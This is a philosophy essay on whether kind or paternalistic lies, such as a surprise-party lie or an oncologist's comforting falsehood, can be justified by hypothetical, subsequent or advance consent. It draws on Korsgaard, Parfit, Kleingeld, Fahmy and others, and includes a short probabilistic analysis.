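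Pallikkathayil and Fahmy both start instead from what people owe one another. Pallikkathayil holds that you treat someone merely as a means if you violate her rights or express a denial of her equal standing. Fahmy holds that you do so if you use her in a way that violates a duty you owe her. Daniel might not have treated Priya merely as a means on either account, since he doesn't seem to look down on her or to take anything she had a right to. But to apply Fahmy's account, we would first have to know whether he owed her the truth about Saturday.

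### Changing the party

Changing the example slightly helps show when friends owe each other the truth. Suppose Priya has told her friends that she can't bear surprises, and Daniel tells her the same lie about the table. Now he does seem to wrong her, and misleading her with a true remark, as Ruth did, would hardly be better. Korsgaard's test can't explain the difference, because Priya is equally ignorant in both cases. A new friend who didn't know whether she liked surprises would be an intermediate case, because he would risk spoiling her evening.

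In the original story, Priya is wrong about very little that affects her plans. She expects to spend Saturday evening in a restaurant with a friend, and she does. Suppose she had meant to visit her father in the hospital that weekend, but puts it off because Daniel says he is moving abroad on Sunday. Daniel still means well, and the party may be just as good, but she would have wanted to know the facts before putting off the visit, much as a buyer wants to know the material facts before a purchase.

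How long a deception lasts seems to matter mainly because of what the deceived person does and feels while it lasts. If Daniel told Priya one small lie about Saturday a year in advance, and she wrote it in her calendar and thought no more about it, the extra months would hardly matter. If her friends spent the year pretending to have lost interest in her, to make the party more of a surprise, she would have had a lonely year for the sake of one evening.

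Even those friends would mean to tell her the truth. A surprise party works only if the deception ends, whereas Kant's borrower doesn't want the lender to find out. Strudler doesn't think it matters morally that players learn the truth at the end of *Liar, Liar* and negotiators usually don't. At a party, learning the truth does seem to matter. Priya finds out who lied to her and what about, so she can complain and tell her friends never to do it again. She couldn't do either if they had arranged for thirty people to wander into the restaurant as if by coincidence and never told her it was planned.

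Suppose instead that Priya's friends run a video channel and throw the party to film her face as she walks in. The lie is the same and just as short, and Priya may have a wonderful time. But they would have done it to anyone with an expressive face, which comes much closer to using her merely as a means. Kleingeld describes a far grimmer case, in which a genocidal dictator forces people into dangerous medical experiments and one of them turns out to be willing because he thinks the results will help many others. Kleingeld doubts that his willingness makes much moral difference to what the dictator does, since she would have used him regardless. Priya's enjoyment makes as little moral difference to what her friends do. Daniel never asked her either, but he would have dropped the plan if he had learned that she would hate it.

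## Is it enough that the person would have agreed?

Daniel's best defense is that Priya would have said yes if he could have asked her without spoiling the surprise. Doctors who tell patients comforting falsehoods can say much the same. Suppose Walter, who is seventy-one and clear-headed, asks his oncologist, Dr. Amin, whether his treatment has worked. It hasn't, there is nothing else to try, and he probably has less than a year to live. His daughter is getting married next month. Dr. Amin tells him that the scan looks good, because she thinks he would want to enjoy the wedding. She may well be right about that.

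### Parfit's principle of rational consent

In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) thinks that Korsgaard and O'Neill misread Kant's remark that the lender "cannot possibly agree". When people say they cannot possibly agree to a proposal, they usually mean they have decisive reasons to refuse, not that they had no chance to agree. Parfit therefore attributes to Kant a Rational Consent Principle, under which it is wrong to treat people in ways they could not rationally consent to if they knew all the relevant facts.

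One of Parfit's examples is a lie that saves a life. You ask me whether Grey committed a murder. He did, but if you knew, you couldn't hide it from him, and he would kill you to protect himself. So I lie. I couldn't have asked your permission without giving the answer away, but Parfit calls this "a merely technical problem". If you could erase particular memories, you could agree to the lie and then forget our conversation. He thinks it would be absurd to call the lie wrong just because you lack this ability. In his view, the lie is as innocent as those people tell to arrange a surprise party.

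Parfit also argues that we can't give everyone a say in how we treat them. Suppose you and a stranger called Black are trapped in collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. They are morally permitted to save Black without your agreement. Parfit thinks you could rationally agree to this, since dying is much worse than losing a leg. But you could also rationally refuse, because we often have sufficient reason to choose either what is best for ourselves or what is best overall.

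This makes the principle quite permissive about kind lies. Walter may have sufficient reason both to accept a few weeks of false hope and to reject them. If so, the principle does not condemn Dr. Amin's lie, even if Walter would have refused. Fahmy complains that "consent" is a misleading word here because the principle leaves out the person's choice.

Parfit considers a related objection, which he credits to the philosopher Ingmar Persson. A rapist can't defend himself by saying that his victim could have had good reason to sleep with him, because she could not rationally have agreed to sex without her actual consent. Parfit revises the principle to ask whether the person could rationally have given consent in advance that she could not later withdraw. People could seldom rationally give such consent to sex, because it matters so much whether they are willing at the time. But before anesthetics,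 they could rationally agree to be held down during surgery, knowing that pain would distort their judgment.

Walter might rationally have given Dr. Amin that kind of permission, but this would not be enough to show that her act is permissible. Under the principle, it is wrong to treat people in ways to which they could not rationally consent, but other acts may also be wrong. Parfit also admits that the principle may be too paternalistic when an act affects only one person, since we may think we should treat that person only as she chooses, even if her choice is irrational. This concern applies to Dr. Amin's case because she is deciding only about Walter, whereas the rescuers also had to consider Black's life.

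The lie may also affect more than Walter's happiness. In *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, Fehige and Wessels (2019) argue that most people want, for its own sake, not to have false beliefs about most things. If a person's welfare consists in getting what she wants, then a false belief can be a harm in itself. They imagine connecting a sleeping woman to a machine that gives her endless pleasure, although she strongly wanted to stay in touch with her real life. She never finds out, but she still hasn't got what she wanted. If Walter has a similar desire, the lie harms him even if he dies happy. How much it harms him depends on how strong the desire is, which Dr. Amin would have to guess.

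### What the person's own values support

Parfit asks what a person has reason to accept. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, pays more attention to what matters to that particular person. He begins with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion and would have agreed to it if she had been awake. Her hypothetical agreement seems to help make the transfusion permissible, but it is not obvious why. A person doesn't exercise her power to consent just because she would have exercised it. And if the patient would have agreed because she wants to live, perhaps that wish justifies the transfusion and the hypothetical agreement adds nothing.

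Enoch answers that actual consent protects two things. One is *nonalienation*, roughly a person's ability to live by the commitments she identifies with. The other is *sovereignty*, her having the last say over certain matters. He thinks hypothetical consent can stand in for actual consent when the concern is nonalienation, but never when it is sovereignty.

To explain nonalienation, Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both have refused a transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist who would have refused because of her faith. The other is afraid of needles and would gladly be rid of the fear. Enoch thinks treating the first patient is more troubling, because it goes against something central to who she is. This helps with the worry that hypothetical consent has no moral significance of its own, since the doctors needn't think her religious reasons are good, only that the commitment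 is hers. In a footnote, he applies the distinction to deception. If both patients would be upset to learn about the transfusion, he thinks it would be much less wrong to hide it from the one who fears needles.

His example of sovereignty is a daughter who won't pass her father the salt because she worries about his health. The decision is the father's because it is his dinner, even though salting it isn't one of his deepest commitments. Once he has insisted, it makes no difference that he would have agreed with her under other conditions.

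If Dr. Amin knows that Walter has always avoided bad news and cares far more about his family than about medical facts, her lie may fit his deepest commitments. But he is awake and he has asked, so lying to him is rather like falsely telling your father that you have run out of salt. If Walter has the last say over whether to learn his own prognosis, he has a complaint that she cannot answer by showing how well she knows him.

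Priya is more like the unconscious patient. Her friends can't consult her without ruining the surprise, and she hasn't claimed the right to decide whether she knows about it. But if she asked Daniel whether a party was planned and made clear that she really wanted the truth, he would have the same problem as Dr. Amin.

### Approval after the event

Priya can tell her friends after the party that she didn't mind the lie. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) argues that such approval can have the same moral force as permission given beforehand. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin had suggested something similar about parents, who may restrict a child hoping she will later see that they were right. Chwang acknowledges that most philosophers had abandoned the idea.

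Chwang thinks they went wrong by confusing consent with gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into the bag. You may be glad he did it and still want him to pay for the bag. Chwang thinks consent means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim against the other person, and you can do this without being glad. For example, a graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper and asked permission afterward. Chwang had no particular wish for the citation, but he didn't mind.

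The distinction matters for kind lies because people can easily mistake gratitude for permission. Walter might learn the truth in the spring, be glad he enjoyed the wedding, and still think Dr. Amin had no right to decide for him.

One objection to relying on later approval is that the person may die before giving it. Chwang replies that permission given beforehand is uncertain too, since someone might trick a surgeon into thinking a patient has agreed. If we judge the surgeon by what she had good reason to believe, we should judge someone who expects later approval in the same way. He thinks expected approval explains John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passerby may seize him, presumably because the man won't mind once he knows the bridge is unsafe.

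This reply helps Daniel much more than it helps Dr. Amin. Priya will know about Daniel's lie by Saturday night. If Dr. Amin's lie works, Walter will never find out, so she can't expect him to approve later. She can only say that he would approve if he knew, which is again hypothetical consent.

A deceiver may also be able to influence the person's approval. Chwang accepts that consent doesn't count if it is obtained by brainwashing, because this bypasses the person's reason. A doctor who admitted one lie to Walter and justified it with another would not bypass Walter's reason in quite the same way, but Walter's forgiveness would hardly count for more than consent obtained by brainwashing.

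Chwang's hardest case is a seducer who ignores a woman's refusal because his partners always change their minds afterward. Chwang thinks we can explain why this is wrong without giving up the view that later consent can count. He says that for sex, a refusal usually outweighs consent given at another time, but he doesn't try to explain why sex needs special rules. If some decisions are so personal that later approval comes too late, whether to know that you are dying could well be one of them.

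### Casting someone else's vote

Korsgaard, in *What’s Wrong With Lying?*, argues that a good guess about what someone would choose doesn't entitle us to choose for her. She concentrates on paternalistic lies, which are told for the good of the person deceived. These lies aren't malicious and need not involve a third person, so if lying is wrong in itself, these cases should show it.

She compares two explanations of what that might be. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can say that people are usually the best judges of what is good for them. But she argues that if there are facts about what is good for people, there should be experts on those facts, who will often know better than the person they are lying to. The Kantian explanation is that Walter has a right to decide what is worth knowing about his life because it is his, even if someone else knows better what is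 good for him.

Korsgaard imagines stealing your voter registration card and voting in your place. When you complain, she tells you that she voted for the candidate you would have chosen. You may be slightly less upset, but she has still wronged you. A paternalistic lie is wrong in the same way, even when the liar is right about what you would have chosen. Korsgaard adds that people who ask for information about their own lives have already decided that they should have it. Dr. Amin may think that Walter hasn't realized how painful the answer could be, but on Korsgaard's view she should assume he has decided that knowing is worth the pain.

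Korsgaard does allow some paternalistic lies. She holds that lying to someone for her own good is justified only when using force on her would be, since lies and force both take decisions away from people. With sane and sober adults, that requires an immediate threat to life and limb. Parfit's lie about Grey seems to pass this test, since I could surely drag you out of a murderer's way. Dr. Amin's lie fails it, because it would be wrong to lock Walter in his room to keep him cheerful.

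Comparing lying to the use of force is a useful check on people who lie too readily. As Korsgaard says, many of us lie to people who are merely upset, although we would use force only on someone who was out of his mind. But it is hard to believe that lying is always as serious as force. Falsely telling a colleague that her presentation went well is nowhere near as bad as holding her in her chair until she feels better. Korsgaard notes that force carries a risk of injury, but holding the colleague down would be outrageous even if it were safe. Korsgaard also suggests that lying may be the deeper violation, since it exploits a person's reason instead of ignoring it. Even so, lies and force could be wrong for the same reason without being equally wrong in every case.

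### People who cannot decide for themselves

Korsgaard's main exception is for people who can't reason for themselves, or whose reasoning is severely impaired by something like insanity or drunkenness. Even then she wants the lie to serve a purpose, and she says the best justifications are protecting the person from physical harm and developing or restoring her autonomy.

Korsgaard warns against using the exception too freely. A physician once told a patient that he had a terrible illness and would probably die, and the patient went home and killed himself. The physician decided not to tell patients the truth about such illnesses again. Korsgaard says that the patient may have been mad with despair, but he may also have had reasons of his own. The physician's disagreement with his decision was not evidence that he was unfit to make it. A doctor could make the same mistake about Walter by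 treating his fear as a sign that he can't cope with the truth.

Korsgaard's own example of a justified lie fits awkwardly with the comparison to force. She thinks we may tell children encouraging lies about how well they are doing, because they need confidence to become independent adults. But people use force to keep children out of the road, not to build their confidence. She points out that we use force on children far more than on adults. That shows children are a special case, but not that every well-meant lie to a child is as justified as pulling her out of traffic.

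Another difficulty is that people are often competent to make some decisions but not others. A drunk man may be unfit to decide whether to drive home, but he can still be owed a truthful answer when he asks whether his wife has called. We need to know whether someone can handle the particular information in question, and we may not be able to infer that from his general competence.

The unconscious Christian Scientist in Enoch's example can't decide anything, but her commitments still count. If Walter had insisted on the truth all his life and then became delirious, a comforting lie would still go against something he cared about. So incapacity may weaken the objection that Dr. Amin is taking over his decision without removing every objection to deceiving him. With dementia, there may also be little prospect of restoring the person's autonomy, which leaves protection from harm as the main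 justification on Korsgaard's list.

### Consent and duty in Walter's case

Kleingeld requires people to make it a principle to use others only with their actual consent, so her verdict on an act depends on the reasoning of the person who does it.

*Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (Kleingeld 2024) illustrates this with two medical researchers. Immanuela takes great care to experiment only on people who have agreed, but one subject's identical twin tricks her by giving consent in the subject's place. Immanuela has not used the subject merely as a means. Maleficent experiments on people even when she believes they haven't agreed. She uses them merely as means even if they had consented without her knowledge.

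So it would not be enough for Dr. Amin to be right about what Walter would have wanted. She would have had to make the lie depend on his actual agreement. But Kleingeld's account applies only if she is *using* him. Kleingeld says that someone who gives CPR to an unconscious jogger only to save her life does not use her as a means. Dr. Amin could say that she is not using Walter either, since she only wants to comfort him.

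But in her 2024 paper, Kleingeld lists deceiving, stealing and taking organs without consent as things people can do only by using someone merely as a means. That would condemn Dr. Amin's lie whatever her motive. Kleingeld could perhaps distinguish the lie from the jogger's rescue by saying that Dr. Amin relies on Walter's trust and reasoning to comfort him, while the jogger's reasoning plays no part in her rescue. Fahmy doubts that the jogger avoids being used, because the rescuer needs her body to save her. *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* objects more broadly that if Kant's formula covers only the people we use, it gives us no positive duties to anyone else.

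Kleingeld also allows rescuers to presume that a collapsed jogger would consent, unless they learn otherwise, for example from a living will. Dr. Amin can't make a similar presumption, because Walter can speak for himself and has just asked for the truth.

Fahmy's account avoids the difficulty about use. She accepts that the rescuer uses the jogger, but says that this is harmless because it violates no duty to the jogger. On this account, whether Dr. Amin has used Walter merely as a means depends on what she owes him. If doctors owe competent patients truthful answers about their prognosis, and Walter hasn't released her from that duty, then she has.

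Kleingeld and Fahmy could therefore both condemn the lie. Their accounts differ more clearly if Walter has told Dr. Amin, "If it's bad news, tell me it's good." On Kleingeld's account, the lie could then be permissible if Walter's consent was genuine and Dr. Amin would not have lied without it. But Kleingeld leaves open whether consent to a general policy covers each application of it. On Fahmy's account, we also have to ask whether Walter can waive the duty.

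Fahmy's examples of duties that nobody can waive are the duties not to kill someone as a means to one's own ends and not to treat someone with disrespect. She derives these from duties that people have to themselves. For example, Kant thinks it is wrong to be servile, so she concludes that we can't give other people permission to deny our equal standing. Preferring not to hear bad news doesn't seem servile, which suggests that Walter can release Dr. Amin from the duty to tell him the truth. A Kantian who thinks every lie is disrespectful would have to say that Walter's permission makes no difference.

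The accounts may also differ if Walter is delirious. Kleingeld would presumably ask what we may assume he consents to. Fahmy says we have a duty to protect people with impaired agency from immediate harm and to restore their agency if we can, and that this duty doesn't depend on consent. That could justify a lie that stops him from pulling out his drip, but would less easily justify one that just keeps him in good spirits for the wedding.

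### What people say about kind lies

Dr. Amin might point out that most people seem to approve of kind lies. *Are liars ethical?* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014) found in three studies that people judged those who lied to help someone to be more moral than those who told the truth. But the first study compared altruistic lies with selfish truths, so the honest person was also the less generous one. This is good evidence that people value kindness, sometimes more than honesty, but weaker evidence that they approve of lying to someone who has asked for the truth when an honest answer could also be kind.

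In *Prosocial Lies*, the same researchers used games played for money to measure how kind lies affect two kinds of trust (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015). Lies meant to help others increased people's trust in the liar's good intentions, and the intentions mattered far more than the deception. But such lies reduced trust in the liar's integrity, which was measured with a game called Rely-or-Verify. A patient who found out about Dr. Amin's lie might therefore be surer that she cared about him but less inclined to believe her next report. He has good reason to want to trust a doctor in both ways.

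Levine has also studied when people think deception is ethical. According to Chicago Booth, her participants were more likely to approve of a lie when they thought the truth would do more harm and had less value. Many accepted lying to people who were emotionally fragile, near death or likely to be confused by the truth, and they were more accepting of lies about things the person could not control. Walter is near death and can't do anything about his cancer, so many of them might side with Dr. Amin. In one study, Levine assigned people to answer as the communicator, the recipient or an outside judge. Participants said they would value ethical deception when they were being lied to, not just when they were lying.

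People may be less likely to approve of a lie when the liar has to guess what is good for someone. A person can resent a lie based on someone else's view of her interests even if it gets her the outcome she preferred, just as you could resent someone who stole your vote and cast it for the candidate you would have chosen. People's reactions to Dr. Amin may depend on whether they see a happy wedding as a clear benefit or as her opinion of what Walter needs.

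People may also approve of a kind lie without trusting someone who admits to telling them. On the podcast Hidden Brain, Levine described an experiment in which participants judged one of two people who told the same lie. One had said that lying is always wrong, and the other had said that it is sometimes wrong. To the researchers' surprise, participants on average thought better of the one who condemned all lying. So even patients who accept the occasional kind lie may not want a doctor who tells them that this is her policy.

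None of this shows what Walter wants. If 80 out of 100 patients in his position would prefer a comforting lie, a doctor who lied to all 100 would be deceiving 20 people who wanted the truth, and she couldn't tell from the survey which 20. The figure might still help her decide what to presume about a patient who couldn't communicate and whom nobody knew.

It is a poorer guide to Walter, because people who ask a direct question are probably more likely than others to want a true answer. If Korsgaard is right, Dr. Amin would not be entitled to decide for him even if she could predict his choice perfectly. She could have found out more by asking him before the scan how much he wanted to know.

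## Can a person agree in advance to be deceived?

Suppose Dr. Amin had asked Walter, and he had answered, "If it's bad news, tell me it's good, even if I ask you straight out." She would then have his actual agreement, given while he was competent and under no pressure. In footnote 7 of *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard considers an arrangement much like this one and doubts that it counts as agreeing to be deceived.

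Korsgaard accepts that people can agree to remain uninformed. Her example is a patient who says to a doctor, "don't tell me if I am fatally ill, even if I ask". But a patient who later asks can't be certain that the answer is true. She then considers someone who agrees to be lied to, but not about anything in particular, and asks whether that person would go on trusting the other party to "this odd agreement".

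She worries that agreeing to be deceived about one question puts a person on guard about that question, and that an open-ended agreement puts the person on guard about everything. If so, the lies would stop working as soon as the person permitted them. This is a claim about what people will believe, so we can test it with numbers.

### What a reassuring answer is worth

Go back to the week before Walter's first tests, and suppose that one in ten patients with his symptoms turns out to be fatally ill. Dr. Amin says "You are fine" to every healthy patient. She says the same to a share of the ill patients, which we can call *q*, and tells the others the truth. If a patient knows her policy and hears that he is fine, the chance that he is fatally ill is

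0.1*q* / (0.9 + 0.1*q*).

The top of the fraction is the chance of being ill and hearing good news. The bottom is the chance of hearing good news at all. For 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, the results are:

| Share of ill patients who hear "You are fine" (*q*) | Healthy patients who hear it | Ill patients who hear it | Chance of illness after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 50 | 5.3% |
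| 1 | 900 | 100 | 10% |

Walter asked for good news whatever the tests showed, so for him *q* is 1. If he remembers asking, hearing "You are fine" leaves him with the same 10 percent chance he had before. He has learned nothing, but Dr. Amin hasn't misled him either. Korsgaard is right about this case, since Walter has agreed to stay uninformed.

If he is ill, Dr. Amin may still have lied to him without deceiving him. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) ties lying to a message's accepted meaning and deception to how the audience interprets it. But we could also say that the two of them have turned "You are fine" into a polite code, like "Madam is not at home". The LessWrong post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* raises a similar puzzle about animals. A predator copies the flashes that its prey use to find mates, and the prey adapt until a flash is no longer evidence of a mate rather than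 a predator. Some writers accept that the predator's flash is then no longer deceptive.

The policy hides the truth only because healthy patients hear the same words as ill ones. If Dr. Amin always said the opposite of what she believed, Walter could work out his results by reversing her answer. Korsgaard makes this point about people who announce that they will lie to murderers. She argues that they should instead announce that they will say whatever hides the truth, which makes them unreliable sources.

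Knowing the policy doesn't fully protect ill patients when the doctor lies to only half of them. The fifty who hear that they are fine correctly lower their estimate of being fatally ill from 10 percent to 5.3 percent, which moves them further from the truth. Sobel likewise finds that deception is compatible with equilibrium, roughly a situation in which everyone has correctly allowed for everyone else's strategy. But this is a mild deception at most, because a patient who thinks he has a 5.3 percent chance of being fatally ill isn't quite wrong about anything unless he treats that chance as zero.

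Those fifty patients can feel better only because the doctor tells the other fifty the truth. If everyone understands the policy, the average estimate across all 1,000 patients stays at 10 percent whatever *q* is, so she can't make all of them more hopeful. If she lies to every ill patient, the 900 healthy ones lose the certainty that an honest doctor could have given them.

Korsgaard's patient doesn't know for sure that the doctor will lie. Suppose Walter thinks there is only an even chance that Dr. Amin will keep their agreement. To him, *q* is in effect 0.5, and her good news lowers his estimate to 5.3 percent. If he thinks the chance is one in ten, his estimate falls to about 1 percent. So Dr. Amin can still deceive him even if he remembers the agreement, to the extent that he doubts she will keep it.

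Patients who dread bad news can also stay partly uninformed without hearing anything false. In *Optimal Revelation of Life-Changing Information*, Schweizer and Szech show that the best test for people who avoid precise genetic tests, because a bad result might leave them desperate, typically gives only two results. The good result is reliable, but some people who get the bad one will never develop the disease, which leaves room for hope. With our 1,000 patients, a test like this might clear 600 of the healthy ones. The other 400 would learn that the illness can't be ruled out and that their chance of having it is 25 percent. *Information Greenhouse* (2024) presents an economic model of a doctor whose news may be painful to the patient. In that model, the best partial disclosure makes either the good news or the bad news completely reliable.

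### How a deception can survive the agreement

Walter might forget what he asked for. He would then take Dr. Amin's word as he would any doctor's, and his estimate of the chance that he was ill would fall from 10 percent to about zero, even if he was ill. Parfit imagined people who could erase the memory of agreeing to a lie, but if a few years passed between the agreement and the lie, ordinary forgetting might be enough.

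People can also remember that they agreed to be deceived without knowing which statements or actions are deceptive. Poker players all know that people sometimes bet heavily on a weak hand to make others think it is strong. Suppose a player's opponents know that one in three of her heavy bets is a bluff. When she bets heavily, they should think she is twice as likely to have a strong hand as a weak one. If she is bluffing, she has misled them, even though they fully accounted for her habits. But if everybody knows that she groans at every hand, good or bad, her groans are only pretence.

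A bluffer uses her opponents to win, and they can't share her aim of beating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on treating persons as means mentions competition as a difficulty for accounts that require people to share each other's ends. Some philosophers see nothing wrong with using people this way if they freely entered the competition and everyone keeps to the rules.

Stage magic also depends on the audience actually believing something false, though they need not believe in magic. Leddington, in *Magic*, argues that spectators must keep believing that what they seem to see is impossible. Someone who thinks the performer really can bend spoons with his mind is just watching a man with unusual powers. When David Copperfield appears to fly above the stage, adult spectators don't believe that he is flying, but the effect is ruined if they even suspect wires. A magician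 therefore tries to rule out every explanation they might think of. Before turning a silver coin into a green poker chip, he might roll up his sleeves and pass the coin around for inspection. The spectators know that he means to fool them, but he still gets them to believe false things about how he does the trick.

A magic show is an example of people consenting to deception, at least if buying a ticket counts as consent, but a play isn't, because its audience takes part in a pretence and doesn't need to believe anything false. Leddington points out that we can see the wires in *Peter Pan* and still enjoy imagining that the actor can fly.

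A magician can also leave people with false beliefs that they never agreed to. In *Fake science* (Lan, Mohr and colleagues, 2018), an amateur magician performed for 90 psychology students in Beijing. Their lecturer hid a coin in one hand, and he found it all four times. He claimed to be reading her facial expressions and muscle movements, but he was using a conjuring device. The researchers had told half the students that he belonged to a magic association and the other half that he belonged to a psychology association, which made no detectable difference. Both groups preferred the psychological explanation to trickery, and the performance left students more convinced that people could use such methods in other situations.

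The university setting may have made the performer seem more credible, and the researchers admit that the label may have been too subtle. Even so, the students who knew he was a magician had reason to expect a trick with the coin, but less reason to expect him to mislead them about psychology, the subject they had come to university to learn.

Third, deception can still work if the person doesn't know when it will begin. Suppose Tom pays a company to play a hoax on him sometime in the next year, much as a user might ask an AI system to do. The hoax is unlikely to start on any particular day, so he goes about his life as usual, and when it comes he may believe it as firmly as any victim of fraud. But the company must avoid reminding him of what he bought. If he gets a letter about a castle left to him by an unknown great-aunt, he will think of the company at once, whereas he may not suspect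 a parcel meant for a neighbor. He may also mistake a genuine call from his bank for the hoax and ignore it.

Tom's example helps answer Korsgaard's question about trust. Suppose Priya has told Daniel that he may lie to her once a year for her amusement. If he tells her a thousand things in that year, she has little reason to doubt any one of them. Walter has more reason for doubt, because only one question matters to him and he knows it is the one Dr. Amin may answer falsely. In research with authorised deception, psychologists tell volunteers beforehand that they will be misled about something, but not what it is.

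### Does general consent cover the particular lie?

Tom agreed to be hoaxed, and he believes the hoax. But a critic could say he agreed to being hoaxed in general, not to this particular hoax.

One defense of general consent is that people often agree to risks without agreeing to every result. In *Not What I Agreed To*, Tilton and Ichikawa (2021) discuss an example from the philosopher Hallie Liberto. A woman has sex knowing there is a small chance of pregnancy, and she becomes pregnant. She would have refused if she had known this would happen. The sex was still consensual, because she consented to the risk, though not to the pregnancy. Similarly, Tom might have turned down the hoax about the parcel if the company had described it to him, but this doesn't show that he never consented to it.

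However, Tilton and Ichikawa also argue that someone who consents to an act doesn't consent to every way of doing it. If you let visitors in at the front door, you can still object when they come back in the middle of the night and walk in without knocking. In their view, when a deceiver does something the other person never agreed to, we can say that the other person consented to something else, rather than that her consent was invalid. What she consented to depends partly on the conventions that give her words and behavior their meaning.

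Nobody chose whether the woman in Liberto's example would become pregnant, but someone at the company chose Tom's hoax, knowing things about it that he didn't. Tom accepted another person's discretion as well as a risk, and he can't supervise how that person uses it. A customer who has agreed to a haircut can watch in the mirror and stop the barber, but Tom can't object to a hoax while he thinks it is real. This is perhaps the best argument against letting general consent cover particular lies.

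A person who agrees to be deceived can't supervise the deception. This is a good reason to read her consent narrowly, but it doesn't show that the consent covers nothing. A patient under anesthetic can't supervise her surgeon either, but her consent still covers the ordinary steps of the operation, though not the removal of a healthy kidney.

Lillehammer, in *Autonomy, consent and the "non-ideal" case*, gives an example that supports this approach. If he lets a student take "some" of his books, she may not take them all, even though in logic "some" is compatible with "all". But he adds that consent can reasonably extend beyond what a person had in mind, because people share expectations about how to interpret it, and demanding a contract that explicitly covered every eventuality would make no sense. Tom's consent could therefore cover a fake parking fine he had never imagined, but not a fake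 call from a hospital about his son, unless he had clearly agreed to hoaxes of that kind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Kleingeld as requiring that a person consent to being used "in a particular manner", but she leaves open whether a person can agree in advance to be deceived. Defenders and critics of general consent disagree about how specific that manner must be.

Whoever asks for general consent also has to be honest about the practice itself. Bromwich and Millum hold that consent is invalidated when the person asking for it deceives, not when the person giving it is merely ignorant of something. Tom doesn't have to know which parking fine will be fake. But if the company tells him the hoax is purely for his amusement when it plans to use the footage in an advertisement, it has deceived him about what he is agreeing to.

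### Changing one's mind

Restless Art's *A gift for fiction* (2017) describes an audience's consent as fundamental to its freedom and dignity because the audience can withdraw it at any time. Theatregoers can easily do so by walking out, since performances happen in set places at set times and people know when they have entered a theatre.

Tom has no such threshold. He can cancel the whole arrangement, but he can't withdraw his consent to a fake parking fine he believes is real. Walter faces a further problem because he told Dr. Amin to lie even if he asked. If he later says, "I really want to know now," she can't tell whether he is ending the agreement or asking the question he told her to answer falsely.

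They could solve this by agreeing on a signal beforehand. Walter might say, "I'm ending our agreement," and Dr. Amin would then have to tell him the truth, including about what she had said before. The company could give Tom a phone number where its staff would always answer his questions honestly. If an apparent emergency frightened him, he could call and find out whether the company was behind it.

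If Walter forgets the agreement, Dr. Amin can deceive him completely, but he can no longer use the signal to stop her. She could remind him at each appointment, but that would put him back on guard. Someone else could instead have the power to stop the deception. Walter's daughter, for example, might know about the agreement and end the deception if she saw him making plans he would never make if he knew the truth.

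Walter might instead want an agreement he can't get out of. In Parfit's wreckage example, you might rationally make a similar agreement by telling the rescuers to save Black's life even if you later change your mind. Stopping halfway could be dangerous, and a change of mind wouldn't make losing the leg much worse for you.

Neither reason applies well to Walter. Dr. Amin can usually stop lying without putting anyone in danger, and a lie is much worse for Walter once he wants the truth. Fear might distort his judgment, as pain distorted the judgment of Parfit's surgical patients, but a frightened man may have excellent reasons for wanting to know whether he is dying.

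Walter may also have judged badly when he made the agreement. Chwang points out that people can consent to something in advance through wishful thinking, without considering all its drawbacks. When Walter was well, he may have pictured himself dancing at the wedding and never thought about the letters he would want to write or the brother he would want to see. If he is still competent, his present wishes should override the agreement.

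Dementia makes that rule harder to apply. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over whether people can bind their later selves by signing advance directives, usually to refuse medical treatment. Jeff McMahan imagines an intellectually proud woman who signs a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she develops dementia. Once she has dementia, she forgets the directive, catches pneumonia and says she wants to live.

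Similar conflicts can arise over lies. Suppose Margaret, soon after her diagnosis, writes that nobody should ever lie to her. Years later, she asks every afternoon when her husband will be home. He is dead, and each time her carers tell her so, she grieves as though for the first time. Her instruction expressed something that mattered to her, but she wrote it for a person who could learn the truth and live with it, and now she forgets the truth within a day. That seems a good reason to look for an answer that neither deceives nor hurts her, such as asking what he was like. If nothing else works, it is much less clear that her instruction should decide what her carers say.

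If Margaret had written instead that her carers could tell her whatever kept her calm, they would have a better defense for lying. They still would not be entitled to ignore her if she became suspicious and demanded to know what was going on. Lillehammer discusses people who are likely to forget or regret a decision, and asks what the point of seeking their consent could be. He compares this, among other things, to asking for someone's opinion when another person will make the final decision. Carers can ask Margaret whether she wants to talk about her husband, and take her answer seriously, without treating her as fully competent.

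Day, James and colleagues interviewed people with dementia, who considered lies acceptable when told in the person's best interest. They thought this depended partly on whether the person would be aware of the lie and on why the carer told it. For *To Lie or Not to Lie* (2020), Casey, Lynch and colleagues held focus groups in Ireland with 14 people who had memory problems and 18 carers. Everyone rejected deliberate lying with the intention to deceive, yet participants accepted a "good lie" or "white lie" in certain circumstances. Perhaps they were using the word "deceive" only for lies told with bad motives. But someone who approves of such lies in an interview hasn't given her own carers permission to tell them.

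Griffin (2018), in *How Would You Like to Be Treated If You Had Dementia*, recommends that people discuss their attitude toward truth and lying before they develop dementia. A friend of Griffin's thought lies might be less painful than the truth, and that staying alive in an institution, even while people lied to her, could be a service to her family. A carer would be unlikely to guess this second reason for giving advance permission.

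### What a valid agreement would have to settle

In Walter's one sentence to Dr. Amin, "bad news" presumably means his scan results, but it could also include news of his daughter's health. The agreement should specify what the lies may be about, since consent covers only what both parties could reasonably expect.

It also needs limits within that subject. If a new treatment became available, a false report about the scan could stop Walter from considering it. If he was about to lend his savings to a friend for ten years, he would want to know that he probably had less than a year to live. Walter could rule out any lie that would affect his treatment, his money or his will, and any lie that served Dr. Amin's interests instead of his.

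An end date matters because people forget agreements and change their minds. Walter's permission might last until the day after the wedding, when Dr. Amin would have to ask him again. Until then, he needs a way to withdraw permission that he can remember and use, and that she can't mistake for an ordinary question.

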